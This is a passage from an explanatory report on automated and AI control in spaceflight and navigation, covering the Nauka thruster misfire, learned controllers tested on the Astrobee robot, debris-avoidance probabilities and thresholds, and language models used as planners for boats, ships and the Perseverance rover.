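American gyroscopes and Russian main thrusters, each with their own computers, control the station's attitude. In June 2007 the Russian computers failed while a space shuttle was visiting. Without them, the station could not have regained control of its attitude after the shuttle left, according to *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control*. The three computers were supposed to back one another up, but a single damp, corroded power-monitoring unit had shut down all of them. Cosmonauts restarted them by bypassing the unit with a cable.

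### Nauka's thrusters fire after docking

On 29 July 2021, Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory module with its own engines, docked with the ISS at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time. At 12:34 p.m., while cosmonauts were preparing to open the hatch, the module's thrusters began to fire. The station lost control of its attitude eight minutes later and regained it at 1:29 p.m., according to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021).

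The crew felt nothing because the station turned so slowly. Alerts reached them and Houston at the same time, a NASA spokesman said in UPI's *Space station mishap caused orbiting lab to rotate 1 1/2 times* (2021). Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, saw an error message about the gyroscopes and wondered whether it was false. He then looked at the video monitors and saw ice and thruster firings, Gizmodo (2021) reported from his interview with the New York Times. The software had detected the rotation, but a person had to look at the video to find the cause.

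Accounts differ on whether software or people ordered the response. Bartels (2021), in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*, reported that the station automatically ordered Zvezda, the Russian service module, to fire its thrusters against the turn. Astronomy reported that Houston handed control to Moscow, which then called on Zvezda. Odyssey, a contractor with two engineers on duty in Houston, adds that the team first had to reconfigure the station, because firing thrusters while it is in the wrong configuration can damage parts of it. The accounts are compatible if people chose which thrusters to use and the software calculated the individual firings.

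Zvezda's thrusters could not counter Nauka's on their own. A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by its distance from the station's centre of mass, and Nauka's thrusters had more leverage. Controllers therefore also used the thrusters of a Progress cargo ship docked elsewhere on the station.

In posts quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude by 540 Degrees* (2021), Scoville explained that nobody could switch off Nauka's thrusters because the module could not yet receive commands through the station and its next pass over a Russian ground station was about 70 minutes away. SpaceNews reported that Russian controllers turned the thrusters off, which conflicts with Scoville's account. Astronomy reports that the thrusters ran out of propellant. Russian controllers did send a command to prevent further firings, but only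 after the station had recovered, which may explain the discrepancy.

The station turned through about 540 degrees. NASA first reported 45 degrees, a reading from early in the event. At the peak rate of 0.56 degrees a second, a full turn takes about 11 minutes. Even at that slow rate, by a rough calculation, the station had about 50 times as much angular momentum as its four gyroscopes together can absorb. Controllers lost contact with the station twice, for four and seven minutes, and locked the solar panels and radiators in place to protect them.

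NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) stated that the crew was never in danger, and the agency later said that the station's rate of turn was well within design limits. These statements don't establish how much the opposing thrusters strained the structure. Sergei Krikalev of the Russian space agency Roscosmos said there appeared to be no damage, but he called the ISS "a rather delicate structure" and said specialists would have to check whether the firings had overstressed any parts (The Moscow Times, 2021).

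Roscosmos blamed a brief software failure that wrongly triggered a command to withdraw from the station. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nauka's Troubled Flight*, Krikalev said that after a restart the module's control system apparently treated Nauka as still in free flight and started a safety routine. As with the safeguard that stopped Cygnus XL's engine, the right response depended on where the craft was. Backing away is sensible for a spacecraft whose navigation has failed near a station, but not for a module already attached to it. A lock that kept the engines off whenever the docking latches were closed might have prevented the accident, even without better software.

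### A neural network that drafts the path

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses electric fans to fly around the cabin. Before each flight, its software needs a path that reaches the goal, stays within the limits on speed and force, and avoids obstacles.

Stanford's planner uses a conventional method called sequential convex programming. It starts with a rough path, replaces the hard problem with a simpler approximation near that path, and solves it. It repeats this around each new path until the path stops changing. The first guess is usually a straight line, called a cold start. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained a neural network to provide a better first guess, called a warm start.

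The network takes in 20 numbers that describe the start, the goal and an obstacle. It returns 76 numbers that describe smooth curves for the robot's motion and the forces needed. It was trained on about 13,000 paths that the conventional optimiser had solved in simulation. On the station, the optimiser reworked each path the network produced and applied the constraints to the result.

On 13 February 2025 the robot flew 18 trajectories, each once from a cold start and once from a warm start. The average planning times were:

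| Type of flight | Cold start | Warm start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s | 7% longer |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s | 58% shorter |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s | 51% shorter |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s | 13% longer |

In Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station*, Banerjee describes the system as "50 to 60% faster, especially in more challenging situations". The saving was in planning time, at most about seven seconds before a flight of more than a minute. The measurements support the claimed speedup for only two of the four types of flight, and each type was tested on only a handful of flights. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network often produced a path straight through them, which the optimiser had to repair. That is a serious weakness, because a robot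 is most likely to need a new plan quickly when something unexpected is in its way.

According to the paper, cold and warm starts led to the same final path in all cases, but its figures don't quite support this. The optimiser's objective value, which measures the force and torque a path requires, averaged 0.39 with warm starts and 0.57 with cold ones for familiar obstacles. For unfamiliar obstacles, the averages were 0.65 and 0.58. The first guess evidently influenced which acceptable path the optimiser found, perhaps by sending it round a different side of an obstacle.

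The optimiser also protects only against obstacles in its model, and it depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Astrobee estimates its position by matching camera images to a map, and it sometimes drifted off even a good path in areas with few visual features. The team chose areas with more features, kept rotation to a minimum and prepared a procedure for aborting a flight.

### A neural network that commands the motion

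The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) gave its network more control by replacing the standard Astrobee controller with a trained policy on 27 May 2025. The policy chose the force and torque throughout each manoeuvre. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes training the policy with PPO, the same reinforcement-learning method used in the ship experiments described earlier. The policy gained points for getting closer to the goal position and orientation, and lost points for moving fast.

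The network has only about 5,400 adjustable numbers because it had to fit into less than a megabyte on the robot. It trained on 10,000 simulated robots in parallel, through 22 levels of increasing difficulty. The first level had a single goal half a metre away, and later ones varied the goal, the orientation and the robot's mass. When tested in the same simulator, the policy reached 92% of its goals to within ten centimetres and 20 degrees, compared with fewer than 10% for a policy trained without the levels.

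The flight test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres, according to Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and lined up to dock again. The first docking attempt failed. An onboard check detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded while the link to the ground was down. The team couldn't determine why the first attempt failed but suspects an error in the robot's estimate of its position.

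NRL's press release, Winget's *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (2025), claimed that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" and didn't mention the failed docking. The learned policy was also less accurate than the standard controller, but stayed within the permitted error. When Stewart and colleagues made a simulated robot seven kilograms lighter, the standard controller coped about as well as the learned one, although training had been hoped to help the robot handle such changes better. The experiment showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation can fly a real robot in orbit, but it gave no reason yet to prefer that policy over the standard controller.

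### What kept the two tests safe

| | Stanford | NRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the network decided | A first draft of each path | Force and torque during each manoeuvre |
| What limited the network | An optimiser that applied the constraints before the robot moved | An error limit that switched to the standard controller during flight |
| Who was watching | NASA operators on the ground, ready to steer remotely | Operators on the ground, with an interruption during the second docking |
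| What a failure could have damaged | The robot, or cabin equipment (the test obstacles were virtual) | The robot, its dock, or cabin equipment |

Stanford's arrangement gives stronger protection against a bad network, because a poor proposal normally only makes planning take longer. NRL's check can't react until the robot has gone wrong by a certain amount, so the robot needs enough space around it for that error. Both arrangements are weak against a wrong position estimate. If Astrobee drifts 20 centimetres to the left without detecting it, Stanford's optimiser approves a path that is 20 centimetres off, and NRL's check measures the error from the wrong place. Switching to the standard controller doesn't help, because it uses the same estimate.

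Stewart says in GovCIO's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* that there are "no good ways to mathematically prove" that such algorithms work correctly. It was reasonable to fly one anyway because a failure could do little harm. Astrobee weighs about nine kilograms, and at 20 centimetres a second it would hit a wall with as much energy as a phone dropped from nine centimetres. Progress M-34 hit Mir with about 170,000 times as much energy. Astrobee also flies in air, with astronauts close enough to grab it, so seven successful minutes would be little evidence of how a learned controller would perform on a cargo ship or on the station itself.

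### The crew's right to override

Crews flying to the ISS must be able to override the automation, unless this would cause a catastrophe. NASA's human-rating standard for spacecraft that carry people has the same rule for "higher level software control and automation", such as automatic aborts and changes of configuration or mode.

Overriding a station's software usually means choosing another mode or switching a program off so that a simpler one takes over, and rarely means steering by hand. A learned controller therefore needs a conventional replacement that is ready to run, as Astrobee had. An override also needs a way to deliver the command. During the Nauka event, the people in charge needed to stop the module's engines but had no way to do so.

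### Why distance moves authority on board

Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. If Nauka's thrusters had fired near Mars at its greatest distance from Earth, Earth would have received the first alert after 22 minutes, and its reply would have arrived after 44. The thrusters would have stopped long before then, so the crew or the onboard software would have had to handle the whole event.

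Slower problems leave time to ask Earth for advice, even from Mars. For example, if the carbon dioxide removal system failed in a 300-cubic-metre cabin with four people, the carbon dioxide level would rise by about 0.7 percentage points a day, so it would take almost a day to go from 0.3% to 1%. The case for onboard authority is therefore strongest for attitude control, sudden leaks and fires.

Under NASA's software guidance, designers should make sure a crewed spacecraft can run its vital functions without help from Earth, and should consider the possibility that the crew is absent or incapacitated. The guidance defines "autonomous" as independent of Earth, so a spacecraft that an astronaut steers by hand can still count as autonomous. Planning for an incapacitated crew can conflict with the right to override the software, because software that must keep an unconscious crew alive can't wait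 for their approval.

NASA designed Gateway, a small station for lunar orbit, to run without a crew for most of the year, with a central program that coordinates the modules and responds to faults. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling Gateway, and its future has been in doubt since. In low Earth orbit, NASA plans to replace the ISS with commercial stations, whose developers have published little about their control software. Plans for learned controllers are more modest. NRL wants to test one on a small satellite and later on robotic arms that repair or refuel spacecraft. Stanford is working on larger networks that might handle unfamiliar obstacles better.

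## Avoiding collisions in orbit

Most objects that pass close to a space station are dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both, and they cross its path at up to 15 kilometres a second. Engineers call a predicted close approach a conjunction. People decide whether the ISS should move out of the way, while software makes that decision for Starlink, SpaceX's fleet of internet satellites, more than a thousand times a day. In both cases, the decision depends on a calculated probability and a fixed threshold, neither of which requires machine learning.

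This works only for objects that radar can follow. The station's shields can stop debris up to about one centimetre across, and the US military reliably tracks objects of ten centimetres or more. In NASA's *Orbital Debris* (2021), the Houston flight controller Jim Cooney describes debris between those sizes as a risk that NASA "can't really do anything about".

### From radar echo to engine burn

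Suppose a piece of an old rocket will cross the station's orbit in three days. NASA (2026) sets out the usual steps in its handbook on collision avoidance:

1. Radars and telescopes of the US Space Surveillance Network measure the fragment's position. They have other military work, so some fragments go a long time between measurements.
2. Software projects the orbits in the catalogue forward and lists every object that will enter a set volume around the station. The US Space Force does this up to three times a day.
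3. The operator receives a message with both objects' predicted positions and velocities at the closest approach, and the uncertainty of each. From these the operator calculates the probability of a collision.
4. New measurements arrive, and the operator repeats the calculation. Most warnings fade at this stage.
5. If the risk stays high, the operator plans a burn and sends the new path back for screening, because it may lead towards something else.
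6. The engines fire, and the operator publishes the new path.

The operator also has to decide how long to wait at step four. A satellite that changes its speed by four millimetres a second will, a day later, be about a kilometre from where it would otherwise have been. With only two hours left, the same shift takes a burn about twelve times as strong. But an operator who waits will more often learn that no burn is necessary.

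### The probability of a collision

As with the docking burns described earlier, a small error in speed puts the predicted position off by kilometres within a day, mostly along the direction of travel. Thin air at the station's height adds drag that varies with solar activity and is hard to forecast. Newman (2026), in *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*, shows a typical result in which the ellipse of uncertainty is small around a well-tracked NASA satellite but so large around the debris that it runs off the picture.

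Because the two objects pass in a fraction of a second, the calculation treats their paths as straight lines and looks at them in a flat plane at right angles to their relative motion. If the objects are small compared with the uncertainty, the probability of a collision is

P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

- P is the probability that the two objects collide during this pass.
- R is the combined radius, the sum of the radii of two spheres that would enclose the objects.
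- x and y are the two components of the predicted miss distance in the plane.
- σx and σy are the standard deviations of the combined position error in those two directions.
- exp is the exponential function.

The formula multiplies the height of a two-dimensional bell curve at the predicted miss by πR², the area in which the objects would touch.

In a hypothetical case, R is 60 metres, which fits the station. The predicted miss is 2,000 metres in x and 400 metres in y, with standard deviations of 1,000 and 200 metres. The first factor is 3,600/400,000, or 0.009. Each miss component is two standard deviations, so the second factor is exp(−4), or 0.018. Their product, the collision probability, is about 1.6 in 10,000, above the 1 in 10,000 threshold at which NASA recommends action.

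The next table keeps the predicted miss the same and changes only the uncertainty.

| σx | σy | Probability | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 100 m | 4 in a billion | No |
| 1,000 m | 200 m | 1.6 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 m | 400 m | 8.3 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 m | 2,000 m | 0.9 in 10,000 | No |

Halving both uncertainties divides the probability by about 40,000. The approximation is rougher in that row because 60 metres is no longer small compared with 100. The exact figure is nearer seven in a billion, but the difference doesn't matter here. Better tracking would normally change the predicted miss as well. If the fragment were heading for the station, new measurements might put the miss at 200 and 40 metres, and with the halved uncertainties the probability would rise to 3%.

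The last row is the dangerous one because the tracking is so poor that the fragment could be almost anywhere. The chance that it is in any particular spot is therefore low, and the collision probability drops below the threshold. Hejduk, Snow and Newman warn in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that the probability can then give a false sense of safety. Software that only compared the probability with a threshold would treat the worst-tracked fragment in the table much like the best-tracked one. It needs to check first whether the tracking data are good enough and, if they aren't, give a response other than "safe", such as a request for more tracking.

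Understated uncertainty is worse still, because nothing looks wrong. If the true errors are those in the second row but the message reports them as half that size, the software calculates a collision probability of 4 in a billion and does not move the spacecraft.

NASA describes this two-dimensional calculation as the most established and widely used method. But it warns in training slides that the calculation will probably understate the risk when two objects drift past each other slowly, because their paths then curve and the danger lasts longer.

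### How the ISS decides

According to Cooney, the station's rules class a conjunction as yellow when the collision probability is above 1 in 100,000, red above 1 in 10,000 and black above 1 in 100. Howorth (2011) reports in *Human Spaceflight Conjunction Operations* that, at the time, the station moved for a yellow conjunction if it was convenient and for a red one whenever it could.

The thresholds are a compromise, because a lower one removes more risk but interrupts more experiments and upsets the schedule of arriving spacecraft. *The analytic basis for debris avoidance operations for the International Space Station* (Foster, 2001) estimated how much risk would remain, and how often the station would have to move, for each possible threshold.

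An object that enters the "pizza box" around the ISS prompts a closer look, but rarely an engine burn. Space.com's *How often does the International Space Station have to dodge space debris?* describes the box as 50 kilometres on each side and four kilometres deep, though it says that the station must manoeuvre if anything enters. Howorth counts 781 conjunctions between the launch of the first module in 1998 and June 2011, and 12 attempts to move the station, four of them by a visiting space shuttle. By November 2024 the total had reached 39, according to Michigan Public's *The International Space Station adjusts its orbit to avoid space debris* (2024).

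When a warning looks serious, trajectory officers in Houston start modelling burns days ahead. In 2011 most burns needed more than 28 hours of planning. The station now has commands for preplanned burns on board, and the officers choose a direction and a size, between 0.3 and one metre a second. US Space Command checks the chosen path against its catalogue. Houston and Moscow decide together, because Russian thrusters usually perform the burn.

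On 19 November 2024, a Progress cargo ship docked to the International Space Station fired its thrusters for five and a half minutes to avoid a piece of a defunct weather satellite. NASA reported that the fragment could have come within about four kilometres of the station without the burn. According to NASA, a similar burn in October 2022 raised the lowest point of the station's orbit by about 1.3 kilometres. In the hypothetical case, one extra kilometre of separation along the y axis would reduce the probability of collision to practically zero.

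Flight controllers can depart from the thresholds. Cooney gives the example of a burn that would force a Soyuz crew on its way to the station to return to Earth and launch again. Because a launch is also dangerous, controllers weigh its risk against the risk of a collision. They also reject unreliable data. Howorth describes checks that require several updates whose predictions vary no more than expected.

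The International Space Station's first attempt to avoid debris, in June 1999, was based on collision probabilities calculated from bad data, and the burn then failed. Howorth describes errors by everyone involved, from identifying the conjunction to checking the planned path. Houston and Moscow clarified their procedures afterwards, and Russia began testing the commands before sending them.

A per-event threshold also handles repeated encounters badly. In April 2011 one fragment was due to pass the station more than 40 times. Four successive passes, over about four and a half hours, had collision probabilities of roughly 0.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.4 in 10,000, so only the second and fourth exceeded the red threshold. The four risks can't simply be added to give 4.4 in 10,000, because they came from the same uncertain orbit and so weren't independent. The station made one burn of half a metre a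 second to deal with the worst of the passes.

Sometimes a warning arrives too late for an avoidance burn. In July 2015 a call woke Cooney at about 2:45 a.m. with such a warning. The crew closed the hatches between modules and waited in their Soyuz, ready to leave, until the debris had passed, and the alert was over by 7 a.m.

### Starlink's automatic avoidance

Starlink satellites plan and carry out their own avoidance burns without a person approving each one. SpaceX staff set the collision risk threshold for a burn, negotiate with other operators and handle unusual cases.

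In its latest half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) gives its collision probability threshold for a manoeuvre as 3 in 10 million, over 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also uses criteria based on the miss distance. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the fleet made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, of which first-generation satellites made 65,137 and second-generation satellites made 142,015. That is an average of one every 76 seconds, too many for a room full of flight controllers to give each one the attention that the ISS gets.

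The size of the fleet also explains the low threshold. If each of the 207,152 events had carried a collision risk just under 1 in 10,000 and SpaceX had ignored them, it could have expected about 20 collisions in six months. Most must have been far less risky. If the average risk had been one in a million, which is still above SpaceX's threshold, all the burns together would have prevented about 0.2 collisions. The count therefore reflects caution and traffic, and reading it as 207,152 near misses would be a mistake.

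Comparisons over time are difficult for the same reason. Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports 148,696 for the previous half-year, so the latest figure is 39% higher, but the fleet also grew. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that an earlier rise, to 144,404 in the six months to May 2025, coincided with a lower threshold.

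A low threshold gives some protection against poor tracking. With a combined radius of six metres instead of 60, every probability in the table is 100 times smaller. The second and last rows become 1.6 and 0.9 in a million, and a Starlink satellite would move in both cases. It would still not move in the first row, so the low threshold gives no extra protection against understated errors. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "overly optimistic" uncertainties and a few publish physically impossible paths.

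### When both objects can move

Debris follows a predictable path, but a working satellite may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Suppose two satellites are due to cross, one 400 metres above the other. The lower one climbs 1,000 metres to pass above. The upper one's operator, unaware of this, raises it 600 metres to widen the gap. Both satellites are now at the same height, although either manoeuvre alone would have been safe. This is the same problem described earlier for automated ships that react to each other.

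Operators therefore need to receive each other's plans in time. A Starlink satellite can calculate a burn quickly, but the US military screens new paths only every eight hours. If a plan just misses one round, the results may take up to 16 hours, so NASA recommends that operators of automated satellites allow that long before a burn. It also recommends that a satellite stick to a plan once it has been announced, that people on the ground be able to pause or abort any automated manoeuvre, and that operators be able to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves its spacecraft.

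In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. ESA and SpaceX had exchanged emails when the collision risk was low, but SpaceX missed later messages about a much higher risk. It blamed a fault in its paging system.

A more serious dispute followed in 2021, when China told the United Nations that its Tiangong space station, with astronauts aboard, had moved out of the way of Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October. The first satellite had descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382, near the station's height. The second was manoeuvring continuously, and China said it did not know the manoeuvring strategy and could not judge the error in the satellite's predicted path. The United States replied that it had found no significant probability of collision in either case, so an emergency warning had not been necessary.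 China later said its emails had gone unanswered.

Both accounts of the risk could be right. An operator that doesn't know a satellite's planned burns has to allow for one at any moment, so it must assume a larger uncertainty in the satellite's position than an operator that knows them. In the hypothetical case, that difference alone raises the collision risk from 4 in a billion to 1.6 in 10,000. China acted reasonably on what it knew when it moved a crewed station, and SpaceX could have made the move unnecessary by getting its plans to Tiangong's controllers.

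The complaints now go both ways. SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither planned paths nor contact details. Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that one Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, had caused 1,143 Starlink manoeuvres in a year. In the latest half-year it caused 1,740. Five of the ten objects that Starlink avoided most often are Chinese, but four others belong to the imaging company Satellogic, and all ten account for only 6.5% of the manoeuvres. The list doesn't show who behaved badly, because two satellites in neighbouring orbits will often pass close to each other however carefully their owners fly them.

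### Who gives way

COLREG determines which of two ships meeting at sea must keep clear. No binding rule does this for spacecraft in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty calls on states to have "due regard" for one another's interests, but it doesn't specify whether a satellite should manoeuvre. ISO's *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* covers decision criteria and data sharing, but an ISO standard binds an operator only if a law, licence or contract requires it.

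Requiring the satellite better able to move to give way would protect satellites without engines, but it would put the burden of manoeuvring on operators who paid for engines. A rule that newcomers give way would favour whoever filled an orbit first.

In the meantime, operators make private arrangements. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees to split the responsibility by time. The visitor may act while the conjunction is still far off, and SpaceX then takes over and can deal with any remaining risk. The two sides don't have to call each other each time, and if the visitor's burn fails, SpaceX can still act. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the half-year, so SpaceX gives way in nearly all the other cases. This depends on SpaceX's willingness to keep using propellant, and it does not settle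 who should move when two large fleets both expect to move last.

NASA has tried to automate agreement between operators. Its Starling mission, four small satellites launched in 2023, tested coordination with Starlink after completing its main experiments. The two sides shared their planned paths through an automated system so that each could account for the other's plans. NASA's handbook, which does not name Starling, describes work with industry on a ground hub that screens new paths in near real time and lets two spacecraft settle which one is responsible for a conjunction. Such a system would remove most of the 16-hour delay. However, the Starling test involved two willing partners, so it did not address the hard cases, in which operators share no information.

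The hub might eventually become part of TraCSS, the civil traffic coordination system that the US Department of Commerce is building to take over routine warnings from the military. Space Intel Report wrote in April 2025 that the department expected full operation by the following January. In 2025 the White House also proposed ending the programme. In August 2026 NASA's handbook still described TraCSS as under development and referred operators to the Space Force for screening. Even if completed, TraCSS would mainly provide warnings and information. It would have no general power to order a satellite to move, so it would have less authority than a vessel traffic service has over ships in its waters.

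### Machine learning in collision avoidance

The established process for avoiding collisions, from tracking objects to firing thrusters, uses physics, statistics and fixed thresholds. SpaceX has not published its onboard software, but the rule it describes to the regulator does not require a learned model. Machine learning can play a supporting role. In 2024, the US tracking company Slingshot Aerospace announced a machine-learning tool that identifies satellites behaving unusually within large fleets, which could alert an analyst to a failure or an unannounced manoeuvre.

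Researchers have proposed more central uses for AI, such as forecasting atmospheric drag more accurately or planning avoidance burns with neural networks trained in simulation. The best-tested idea is to predict how the risk in a collision warning will change, so that operators could dismiss harmless warnings earlier. In 2019 ESA gave competitors a large set of past warnings and asked them to forecast the final risk of each from messages sent at least two days before the closest approach. Most entries did worse than simply repeating the latest risk estimate.

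More data may improve that result, but real collisions are too rare to learn from. The only major accidental collision between two intact satellites in the catalogue was in 2009, when Iridium 33 hit the defunct Cosmos 2251. A model therefore learns to predict the last calculated collision probability instead of whether a collision will happen. If the error estimates in the tracking data are too low, the model also learns to reproduce the resulting mistakes in that probability.

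## Language models as navigators and controllers

The controllers described so far work with positions, speeds and distances. A small blue-and-white flag on a buoy means that divers are in the water nearby, so a boat should slow down and stay well away. A sailor would know this, but a ship's object detector would register the buoy only as an obstacle to pass at a safe distance. Engineers could train a detector to recognise the flag, but they would need other detectors for burning boats and hand-painted keep-out signs, and these would still miss anything nobody had anticipated.

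Language models appeal to designers because their training covers a huge range of subjects, including diving flags. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. Both kinds can also use a rulebook, or a radio message such as "my steering has failed", which can't be entered into a closest point of approach (CPA) calculation.

A model can have one of three roles in a control system. An adviser makes recommendations to the person steering. *Navigation-GPT* (2025), for example, proposes a compact model that acts "like a first-mate" and offers lookout reports and navigation hints. A planner proposes a route or manoeuvre that people or other software check before the vehicle moves. A direct controller issues commands that take effect immediately.

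### Choosing a manoeuvre from one picture

*Foundation models on the bridge* tested a planner called Semantic Lookout, which is meant to keep a boat safe between an alert and the moment an operator ashore takes over. It works in four steps:

1. A fast, cheap monitor detects that the scene is unusual and raises an alert.
2. A trained image network marks the water in the camera picture. Conventional software draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat, discards those that leave the water or pass too close to its edge, and numbers up to 15 of the rest on the picture.
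3. A vision-language model receives the picture and returns one number, with a few words about the hazard. Zero means holding position.
4. A conventional controller follows the chosen path at one knot.

If the model's answer is late or in the wrong format, the boat holds position and the system notifies the operator.

The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. But under the published formula, the joystick command starts at half strength while the software's command is still at full strength, and the balance then shifts until the operator has sole control. If the two commands were equal and opposite, the boat would at first still follow the software. This is hard to reconcile with the MASS Code's call for an override that gives control immediately.

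The researchers tested models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diving flags, people in the water, fires and signs. An image generator had added the fires and signs to real pictures. Each model received a score between 0 and 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a sensible response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took 5.7 seconds on average, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. GPT-5 also marked the answers by comparing them with descriptions that people had written. The marking was blind to which company's model had produced each answer, but GPT-5 may still have given higher scores to answers written in its own style.

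Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked the acceptable paths in each picture. In 27 of the 40 scenes, the best model, using a majority vote over three answers, chose a path that at least 60% of them accepted. By the same standard, always holding position would have succeeded in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20.

In ten simulated fire scenes, the chosen paths took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute. One scene accounted for 19.5 of the 35 metres gained, so the average does not represent the typical result well.

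The team also ran the system five times on a real boat in a sheltered harbour, with a diving flag as the hazard. A person raised the alert by hand, the model responded after about 30 seconds, and an operator ashore then took over and docked the boat. These runs showed that the parts work together, but they didn't test whether the monitor would have detected the flag.

### CORALL and the collision rules

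According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, verifying that software applies COLREG reliably is a major challenge. In *CORALL* (2026), Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem use a language model to apply COLREG.

Once a second, the model, GPT-4.1 Nano, gets a short text but no pictures. The text gives the other ships' distance, bearing, CPA and TCPA, a risk score and some recent history. The model returns the rule that applies, an action and an explanation. The action can only be to turn to starboard, turn to port or stand on, and a fixed formula converts it into a heading. The paper mentions a validation step in between but doesn't describe what it would reject, so CORALL comes closer to direct control than Semantic Lookout does.

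CORALL avoided collisions in all 22 encounters in a standard set of simulations, each with up to three other ships. However, its steering formula gives the model's decision no weight until another ship is within half a nautical mile. The simulated ship travels at 25 knots and the others at ten, so in a head-on encounter they would meet 51 seconds later, which few officers would consider "ample time". Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that no experienced mariners assessed the manoeuvres and that the simulated sensors were ideal.

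They also counted the model's correct decisions in two of the encounters, using several versions of the system. Between 88% and 97% of decisions were correct in a head-on encounter, but only 75% to 85% were correct in an encounter with three other ships. At one decision a second, even 85% accuracy means about nine wrong decisions a minute. One wrong decision hardly affects a ship's course, but several in a row could change it significantly.

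*Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* (Silwal and Dubey, 2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five multi-vessel encounters. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, but all three models had trouble following the COLREGs consistently. Avoiding collisions was also easier than following the rules in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier.

### Two planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned with Claude, a model made by Anthropic. People normally plan these routes as waypoints because of the signal delay between Earth and Mars. This time the model worked from orbital images and slope data, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). It identified rocks and sand ripples, laid out a path in ten-metre segments and wrote the commands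 in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. JPL's article describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but that fits the first draft better than the plan sent to Mars. During the drive, the rover's conventional AutoNav software could still steer around obstacles between waypoints.

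This was a sensible place to use a language model, because a slow answer did no harm and people had time to find mistakes. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. But a bad route could still have trapped the rover, as happened in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. Two successful drives can't confirm the estimate, and neither account compares Claude's routes with human-planned routes over the same terrain.

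### Assistants aboard the stations

The language models on space stations have much less authority. In August 2024 the contractor Booz Allen announced that it had installed one on the ISS. GovExec's *Generative AI tool is deployed aboard the International Space Station* (2024) reported this as the first documented use of generative AI in space. The model searches instruction manuals and operational documents in response to ordinary questions, according to Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space*. A successor, Space Llama, uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and passed a test on the station on 24 April 2025. Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025) says Space Llama is meant to replace paper documents and reduce the need for instructions from the ground.

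China's Tiangong station received a model called Wukong AI in July 2025. Its knowledge base centres on aerospace flight standards, according to China Daily's *Space station crew gains AI assistant* (2025). Mezha reports that the crew asked Wukong for a work schedule before a spacewalk and that it supplied links and instructions.

None of these accounts describes a model that can operate station equipment. Bad advice could still cause harm if it led an astronaut to close the wrong valve, but the astronaut would have a chance to notice the mistake.

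| System | What the model could command | What stood between the model and the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Space Llama, Wukong AI | Nothing, as far as published accounts show | The crew |
| Claude for Perseverance | Waypoints for two drives | A simulation, JPL's engineers and AutoNav |
| Semantic Lookout | One of up to 15 short paths, or holding position | A filter that removed unsafe paths beforehand, and an operator with a joystick |
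| CORALL | Turn to port, turn to starboard or stand on | A fixed steering formula (simulation only) |

### Slow answers

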